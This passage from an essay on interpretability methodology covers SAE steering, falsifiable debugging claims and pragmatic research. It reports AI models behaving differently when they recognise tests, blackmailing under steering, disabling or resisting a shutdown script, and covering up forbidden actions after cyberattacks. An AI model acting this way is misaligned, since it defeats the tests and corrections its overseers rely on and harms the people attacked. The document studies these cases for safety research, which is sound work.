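A defender of these tools could say that they are meant to suggest explanations, which other experiments can test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four of the NLA case studies: the language switching, the ignored calculator, the rhyme planning, and a problem on which Opus 4.6 kept stating a wrong answer after working out the right one. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for five hypotheses, ten times each. The table shows how often the cause the NLA researchers reported came first, or among the first three.

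| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first | Opus 4.1, top three | Opus 4.5, first | Opus 4.5, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Ignored calculator | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

An engineer with only a description of the fault could thus have guessed the cause within a few tries. The NLA researchers already suspected, before they used the NLA, that the repeated wrong answer came from a memorised problem with an incorrect answer.

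The table supports only limited conclusions. It covers four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have hinted at them through the details they chose. Anthropic had also published the finding about rhymes for an earlier model, so the two Claude models could have learned of it in training. Still, the results put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a tool found a cause nobody would have thought of.

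Generating a hypothesis means putting the right cause on the list. Discriminating between hypotheses means finding evidence that fits one item on the list better than the others. For two explanations $H_1$ and $H_2$ and some evidence $E$,

$$\frac{\Pr(H_1 \mid E)}{\Pr(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(H_1)}{\Pr(H_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(E \mid H_1)}{\Pr(E \mid H_2)} ,$$

so evidence that both explanations predict equally well leaves the odds where they were.

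Faulty training examples might have caused the model's replies in Russian, or the model might have been overeager to accommodate users who seemed foreign. NLA descriptions that mention Russian early in the prompt are likely under either explanation, so they barely change the odds. Finding faulty examples in the training data is stronger evidence for the first explanation. If the chance of finding them is 90% when they cause the fault and 10% when they don't (invented figures), finding them moves even odds to nine to one. The NLA helped show where to look, but the search through the data provided most of the evidence that distinguished the two explanations.

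Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get close to the cause of a strange behaviour. If so, the hard part is working out which guess is right. They accept that generating hypotheses matters for other jobs, such as scanning thousands of conversations for anything unusual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a leading question. A tool that must answer "Does the model think this user is Russian?" can produce a plausible but false yes, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted was not given that cue.

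### A narrow fault in generated code

The most convincing repair with SAE latents so far addressed a much more mundane problem than misalignment. The company Benchify used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to expose bugs. It didn't want the tests to contain regular expressions (regexes), a compact notation for text patterns, but the model kept using them. *Sam Marks's Shortform* reports that the company had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. The instructions were so long that fixing the regexes with a prompt made the model break other rules.

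For the Sieve project, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024, *sieve coding*) trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. They used latents for regexes to detect regexes and to steer the model away from writing them. The latents worked better than directions the team fitted to labelled examples, and had fewer side effects. Marks, who was not involved, called it the first known use of SAEs on a problem that had come up in practice.

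Sieve was easier to test than the repairs for misalignment because the fault is visible in the text. A short program can count regexes without relying on a grader's judgment of what is misaligned or provocative, and running the tests shows whether the steered code still works. The claim would have failed if regexes had remained common, if the code had stopped working, or if a better prompt had done as well.

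The claim also didn't depend on the latent's label or on the latent being the only cause. This is close to what Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a fair test of SAEs, namely a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability and in which SAEs are compared with well-built alternatives.

The choice of alternatives is the weakest part of the evidence. Marks estimated a 30% chance or so that the team had been unlucky with its labelled examples, and wanted someone else to confirm that no simple change to the prompt would work. A reader of his post suggested detecting regexes in the output and sampling again, which the team hadn't tried. If half of all answers contained a regex, this would take two attempts on average. Resampling would be less practical for a model that had to obey many such rules at once, or for a fault that no program can recognise,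 but on this task it might have worked as well as the latents.

Successes like Sieve remain rare. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) know of only a few, and note that each concerns a single example. SAEs were worse at steering than several simple methods on the AxBench benchmark, although Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that its results understate how well SAEs steer.

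Broader faults in code have proved harder to repair. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports SAE directions that predict well whether a model's program will be wrong. Steering with such directions corrected some programs but broke others that had been right. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) found the same trade-off with latents for the roles that variables play in a program. In two cases, removing latents lowered the share of programs that were correct at the first attempt by 33 and 29 percentage points, which may mean that the intervention disrupted code generation in general. There is less reason to expect one direction to control correctness, which depends on every line, than the use of a regex, which the model can leave out.

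## What a falsifiable debugging claim must state

The Sieve team could test its repair without establishing what its latents represented, because a short program could count the regexes. Most debugging claims also name a feature as the source of a fault. Lee and colleagues would accept such a claim only if it has a stable causal unit, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure. They don't define these three requirements, but the experiments on seeds, side effects, controls and reversals suggest what a claim should state to meet each one.

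### From requirements to conditions

A unit is stable if other researchers can find it again by following a stated rule, but their match is the same causal unit only if it has the same effect. A latent in a new SAE could have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to latent 417 and still leave praise unchanged when ablated. The claim should therefore specify how to find the counterpart, how many new SAEs should contain one, and how large its effect should be. Since a new SAE may divide the same region differently, the rule can count a small group of latents as the counterpart. A direction computed without an SAE, such as the difference between average activations on flattering and blunt replies, is a useful extra check because flaws in SAE training don't affect it.

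Only someone who claims that the model contains a flattery feature needs this much stability. An engineer who plans to ablate latent 417 in a product can keep using the original SAE.

Effects are predictable if the claim specifies their sign, their minimum size, the inputs and intervention strengths for which they should hold, and the side effects to expect. The claim also needs a limit on reversals, where the effect has the opposite sign, because an average can hide them. Even the sign is easy to get wrong. Lee and colleagues cite Sieve as a success but describe it as promoting regex features to help with tasks that required regexes, when the Sieve team suppressed those features.

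Before anyone collects data, clear criteria define which results will count as success, failure or undecided. Without the undecided category, an experimenter with too few essays can present a wide confidence interval as a success or a failure. The criteria should also specify who grades the answers and what happens after an undecided result, such as adding one more batch of essays and then stopping.

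### The flattery claim in full

Here is the claim about latent 417 with every part filled in. All the numbers are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Unit | Latent 417 in the SAE for layer 12, trained with seed 1 |
| Intervention | Set the latent to zero on every token, leaving the rest of the activation alone |
| Inputs | 400 school essays that two teachers have failed, none of them used to choose the latent or the layer |
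| Endpoint | Share of essays that the model praises overall, according to graders who don't know which replies come from the altered model |
| Main prediction | The share falls by at least 20 percentage points, and fewer than 10% of the essays gain praise |
| Controls | For each of 19 directions for unrelated concepts, with edits of the same size, the fall is at least 10 points smaller |
| Rival feature | Ablating latent 588, labelled warm language, lowers praise by at least 10 points less than ablating 417 |
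| Test of the label | Ablating 417 makes the model's letters of condolence less than 0.5 points colder on a five-point scale |
| Side effects | Agreement with mistaken opinions falls; praise for good essays falls by less than 5 points and arithmetic accuracy by less than 2 |
| Stability | At least four of five SAEs with new seeds contain a counterpart (similarity of at least 0.7) whose ablation lowers praise by at least 15 points |

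A prediction about a rate or score passes if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely on the predicted side of the threshold, and fails if the interval lies entirely on the other side. Otherwise, it is undecided. The claim passes if every prediction passes and fails if any prediction fails.

The next table gives three possible outcomes. Predictions that it leaves out pass in all three.

| Result | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
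|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for bad essays | 80% → 50% | 80% → 73% | 80% → 50% |
| 95% interval for the fall, in points | 25 to 35 | 3 to 11 | 25 to 35 |
| Largest fall from a control | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Fall from ablating 588 | 11 | 5 | 28 |
| Change in warmth of condolences | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| New SAEs with a working counterpart | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In outcome A, the claim passes. The engineer can expect ablation to remove at least 20 points of false praise on similar essays, and researchers can call latent 417 a cause of that praise. They can't call it the only cause, because the model still praises half of the essays when the latent is set to zero. They also haven't learned anything about cover letters.

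In outcome B, the claim fails and the engineer should drop the repair. The fall is unlikely to be zero, but a control direction produced almost as large a fall, so the experiment gives little reason to think that flattery contributed to it. A defender of the claim can still name a second latent that took over and test that explanation on new essays.

In outcome C, ablation removes as much false praise as in outcome A, yet the claim fails. Ablating the warm-language latent removes almost as much, and the condolences have become much colder, so latent 417 probably represents warmth. The engineer may still want the repair if colder condolences are acceptable, but a report that the model praised bad essays because of a flattery feature would be wrong. The claim that latent 417 represents warmth needs its own test, because these results suggested it.

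The more predictions a claim makes, the more likely it is to fail at least one test even if it is true. The claim contains nine predictions. If all nine are true and each independently has a 95% chance of passing, the chance that they all pass is $0.95^{9}$, or about 63%. Larger samples help, and so does deciding which predictions a given conclusion needs.

### A fix and a diagnosis

Outcome C separates two claims that debugging reports often merge: "this change fixes the fault" and "this feature caused the fault". A small example shows how a fix can work when the diagnosis is wrong. Let praise be

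$$m = 2h_{902} + h_{417},$$

where $h_{902}$ and $h_{417}$ are the activation's components along the directions of two latents, which are perpendicular. On a bad essay, $h_{902}$ is 1 and $h_{417}$ is 0, so praise is 2 and all of it comes from latent 902. Pushing the activation two units backwards along the direction of 417 lowers praise to 0. The fix succeeds although 417 had no part in the fault. Ablating 417 would have changed nothing, which is why a successful steering experiment is weaker evidence for a diagnosis than a successful ablation.

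To justify a fix, an engineer has to show that the fault becomes rarer on new inputs, that the side effects are tolerable, and that no easier change does as well. A fix can meet these conditions even if the feature's label is wrong or the effect isn't specific to that feature. For example, if any edit of the same size removed false praise without doing harm, the engineer could use whichever was most convenient.

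A diagnosis takes more evidence. The latent's value should differ between faulty and sound replies to similar prompts. Replacing its value in the faulty runs with its value from the sound runs should remove the fault, and the reverse replacement should produce it. These tests use values the model reaches on its own, so they avoid the unnaturally strong pushes that often make steering work. The diagnosis also has to hold up under the controls and the comparison with rival features, but it doesn't have to lead to a usable fix.

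An engineer can do without a diagnosis when the fault is visible, as the regexes were, but not when it is hidden. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, uses Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness as its main example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind presents this as the repair of a broken test.

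Alternatively, a footnote in the post suggests, Sonnet might never misbehave in ordinary use, and the 8% might have come from concepts related to misalignment in the vector. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but considers it an important alternative to check. If it did happen, the intervention created the behaviour it seemed to reveal, and the test remains flawed. Nobody can check the result against how the model would have behaved had it not recognised the test, so in this case the fix can be trusted only as far as the diagnosis can.

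The choice of vector matters for the same reason. According to Google DeepMind, several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't lead to blackmail. An experimenter who tried vectors until blackmail appeared would learn little about the model's hidden tendencies. The post therefore recommends choosing vectors by how well they suppress evaluation awareness, without optimising for the rate of misalignment.

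Lee and colleagues consider falsifiability and reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for acting on an explanation, because two reproducible explanations can still imply different repairs. A prediction about untested conditions, such as the letters of condolence in the flattery claim, decides between them.

### Comparing the fix with prompting and retraining

An engineer who wants less false praise could instead add "Don't praise work that doesn't deserve it" to the prompt, or fine-tune the model on honest reviews. If the added sentence lowers praise from 80% to 45% with fewer side effects, nobody should maintain an SAE for the same purpose. That wouldn't affect the causal claim about latent 417, because a better remedy doesn't change what the latent does.

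The simpler remedy, a new prompt, can also test the diagnosis. If the prompt lowers praise and latent 417 becomes less active on the same essays, the prompt may work through the latent. If praise falls while the latent stays as active as before, any diagnosis that treats the latent's activity as enough to produce praise is wrong.

In early 2025, the AxBench benchmark compared ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a chosen concept. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE latents did poorly. Later results are more mixed. Bas and Novak, who steered without an SAE, found steering slightly better than prompting for personality traits but far worse for imitating public figures. The best method against evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 also used no SAE. According to Google DeepMind, SAEs failed to beat a vector computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts in that case. More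 realistic tests would have been the obvious alternative to steering, but the model can detect text written by language models, which rules out most easy ways to produce such tests.

Google DeepMind also describes a fault that its researchers diagnosed by prompting alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a terminal and was told that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that the cause was confusion over two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

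This prediction was falsifiable, and testing it required no access to activations. But a prompt can fix a behavior without confirming the diagnosis behind it. A model with a mild preference for staying on might also obey a firm order, so the result doesn't fully separate confusion from a weak motive to resist. In follow-up work, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

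Comparisons like these are fair only if each method gets similar effort. If an experimenter tries twenty steering strengths at five layers and compares the best result with the first prompt they thought of, the comparison favours steering. The experimenter should also test every method on the same held-out inputs and check for the same side effects.

### Disclosing identification assumptions

A diagnosis relies on assumptions that the experiment doesn't test. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state them. They take the idea from econometrics, where a paper on the effect of schooling on wages has to explain why its data reveal that effect and not, say, the effect of having richer parents. Under their proposal, a paper would

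- state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim or reports an association;
- name the strategy that supports the causal claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- test each core assumption, analyse how much the conclusions depend on it, or name a result that would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

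Lin and Liu list four common assumptions about SAEs: that the dictionary matches the model's own features and isn't one of many equally good ways to divide up the activations, that its features don't split into simpler ones, that each feature stands for a single concept, and that together the features include everything that matters causally. Lin and Liu argue that authors often report a good score in place of such assumptions, which they call validation metric substitution. For example, successful steering shows that a feature affects the output, but not that it is one of the model's basic units. They also cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the latents in a large SAE were missing from a smaller one.

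Ablating latent 417 lowers praise by 30 points even if a larger SAE splits the latent in two, so the fix doesn't depend on any of the four assumptions. Calling the latent a flattery feature requires assuming that it stands for one concept, and calling it the only cause requires assuming that the dictionary is complete.

Lin and Liu therefore go too far when they write that a causal claim has no meaning without such conditions. Unlike an economist, an experimenter can observe the same case with and without the supposed cause. Measuring the ablation's effect on the tested essays therefore requires very few assumptions, and disclosure matters mainly for claims about mechanisms.

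#### The audit

Lin and Liu audited ten papers from four areas of interpretability to show that disclosure is rare. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. None contained what the audit counted as a full test of falsifiability. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without separating the two, three separated them partly, and two, both critiques of interpretability methods, kept them separate.

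Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and had one person classify them, so they don't offer the figures as estimates for the whole field. They then asked two people to classify 30 papers, and they report that none had a dedicated section. But these two readers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can hardly show what sections a paper contains. Lin and Liu also report that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on which of two ways they used to resolve disagreements between the readers. This finding has the same weakness, because the assumptions may have been in the main text. The ten full papers are better evidence, but they support only the conclusion that some well-known papers have made causal claims without setting out their assumptions in one place.

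Some researchers will object that a compulsory section would soon fill up with stock phrases. Lin and Liu acknowledge the risk and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones. Reviewers can use their fourth requirement as a simple test, since an assumption is probably perfunctory if the authors can't name any result that would count against it.

### Staged and automated tests

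Disclosure concerns what authors write. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes a procedure for what they do, in five stages:

1. Write down the hypotheses and the conditions for success and failure before collecting data.
2. Extract candidate features.
3. Intervene on them.
4. Repeat the interventions on different inputs.
5. Measure how well the features work in use, including their rates of false alarms and missed cases.

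Munigety tried the procedure on GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. An SAE trained on 2,000 such prompts had latents that were very active when a particular name was the right answer and much less active when it was the wrong one. Ablating one of these latents lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by about 0.7, out of 3.7, on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts.

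In the fourth stage, Munigety reworded the prompts so that, for instance, "gave a book to" became "it was John who handed a book to". The latents remained almost as active as before, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the latent that represented the name Sid, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A researcher who had checked only the activations would have concluded that the latents worked equally well on the new wording. Someone who claims that latent 417 causes praise for a wide range of essays therefore has to repeat the ablation across that range, not just show that the latent is active there.

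Other conclusions are less secure. With fifteen latents ablated together, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways. But each latent mattered mainly when the answer was the name it responded to, and the ten most selective latents responded to ten different names. Most of the fifteen ablations were therefore irrelevant to a typical prompt, so the test could hardly reveal redundancy. Munigety also reports that the most selective latents had the smallest effects (correlation −0.56). With ten latents, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

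The procedure didn't guarantee falsifiable hypotheses either. Writing a hypothesis down in advance helps only if some possible result would contradict it. One of Munigety's predictions was that the latents would be necessary, contribute something, or have no effect, which covers nearly any result. Another was that the latents might not work on new kinds of prompt, which no result could contradict.

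#### Testing labels automatically

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that automatically tests one or more candidate labels for a feature. For each label, a language model writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. The system scores the label on seven measures, looks for its weakest points, proposes revisions and repeats the process. If labels with different meanings score about equally well, the system reports all of them and marks the feature as having several meanings.

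This includes rival explanations in the test, which most labelling methods don't do. One latent was originally labelled "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised label mentioned informal French, which was what mainly activated the latent.

Chance alone could produce a high overall success rate. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each feature's original label with the revisions from up to four rounds, and counted a success whenever any revision ranked first. If the original and four revisions were equally good and there were no ties, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The reported rates were 64% with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. A fairer test would choose the best revision on one set of prompts and compare it with the original on another.

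None of the seven measures covers how the feature affects the output. The system can run a steering test, but by default the result doesn't affect the ranking. So a label that survives is a better hypothesis only about what activates the feature.

### Judging interpretability by its uses

Many researchers would regard most of these conditions as a distraction. Google DeepMind's post defends the pragmatic view that people study the inside of models to make them safer or more useful, so they should judge interpretability by whether it helps with real tasks. Google DeepMind recommends choosing an objective task that tracks the larger goal, trying the simplest methods first, and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

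The best argument for this view comes from the team's history. Its researchers spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and for months they measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations with few latents. They learned little from improvements on this measure about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers. The prediction proved largely false, and because of this and similar results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

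The pragmatic view also fits how little anyone understands about models. If engineers had to fully understand a model before repairing it, they could not repair any. The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 only partly understood what was happening inside it, and Google DeepMind argues that this was enough.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team used to aim mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, and now concentrates more on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less than it used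 to.

#### Agreement and disagreement

The two approaches have much in common. Google DeepMind counts making a falsifiable prediction as one kind of task, such as predicting which small prompt change will stop a model from acting deceptively. It also wants researchers to state results in terms of behaviour. In its example, "steering with a vector made from evaluation-related prompts increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this latent matters causally and its top examples suggest evaluation awareness".

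Anyone following that advice needs a control, because in GLM-5 a vector made from sentences about bookshelves changed the blackmail rate about as much as one of the evaluation-awareness vectors did.

The two approaches differ on what a success has to establish. On the pragmatic view, an engineer may use a vector that works without knowing what it represents or whether another method would find it again. The demand for falsifiability also allows this, if the engineer claims only that the vector fixes the problem. Google DeepMind also lets exploratory researchers choose the task after they have found something interesting. This does no harm if they then test the finding on new data, but if they chose the task to fit results they already had, those results can't count as confirming a prediction.

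*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, objects that understanding a model and improving a metric are separate goals, and that researchers will neglect the first to pursue the second. Methods that use activations take extra work, yet they have to compete with simpler methods that don't. The projects that survive will be those that beat a baseline, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

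The danger is real for visible faults, where a fix is all that anyone needs, but it is smaller for the investigations that Lindsey describes. If a model attacks a real system and hides the evidence, blocking that behaviour doesn't show whether the same cause will produce a different incident later. The diagnosis is the useful result in these cases, and an investigator who skips controls and doesn't consider rival explanations may give the public the wrong cause.

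### What the standards would cost

Testing the main part of the fix in the flattery claim means comparing the unaltered model, the ablated model and a better prompt on 400 essays, which takes 1,200 replies. The 19 controls, the rival latent and the five counterparts in new SAEs add 25 conditions, or 10,000 replies. Checking for side effects requires further prompts.

Generating replies takes little compute for most models, but other steps take more time or compute. If teachers need ten minutes per essay, reading each of the 400 essays twice takes about 133 hours, and finding 400 that both teachers fail takes longer. Grading all 11,200 replies at two minutes each would take about 370 hours, so in practice a language model would grade most of them and people would check a sample. Training five more SAEs may take little compute for a small open model and a lot for a large one. Outsiders can't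 train them at all for a model whose activations they can't read.

Meeting the full standard also takes time, and an engineer with a faulty product can't always wait for five new SAEs. They can test the fix, check its side effects and release it without them, while describing the cause as unknown. Exploratory researchers shouldn't have to meet the full standard either, since most latents that look promising will come to nothing and fully testing each one would waste effort. They only have to present what they find as a hypothesis.
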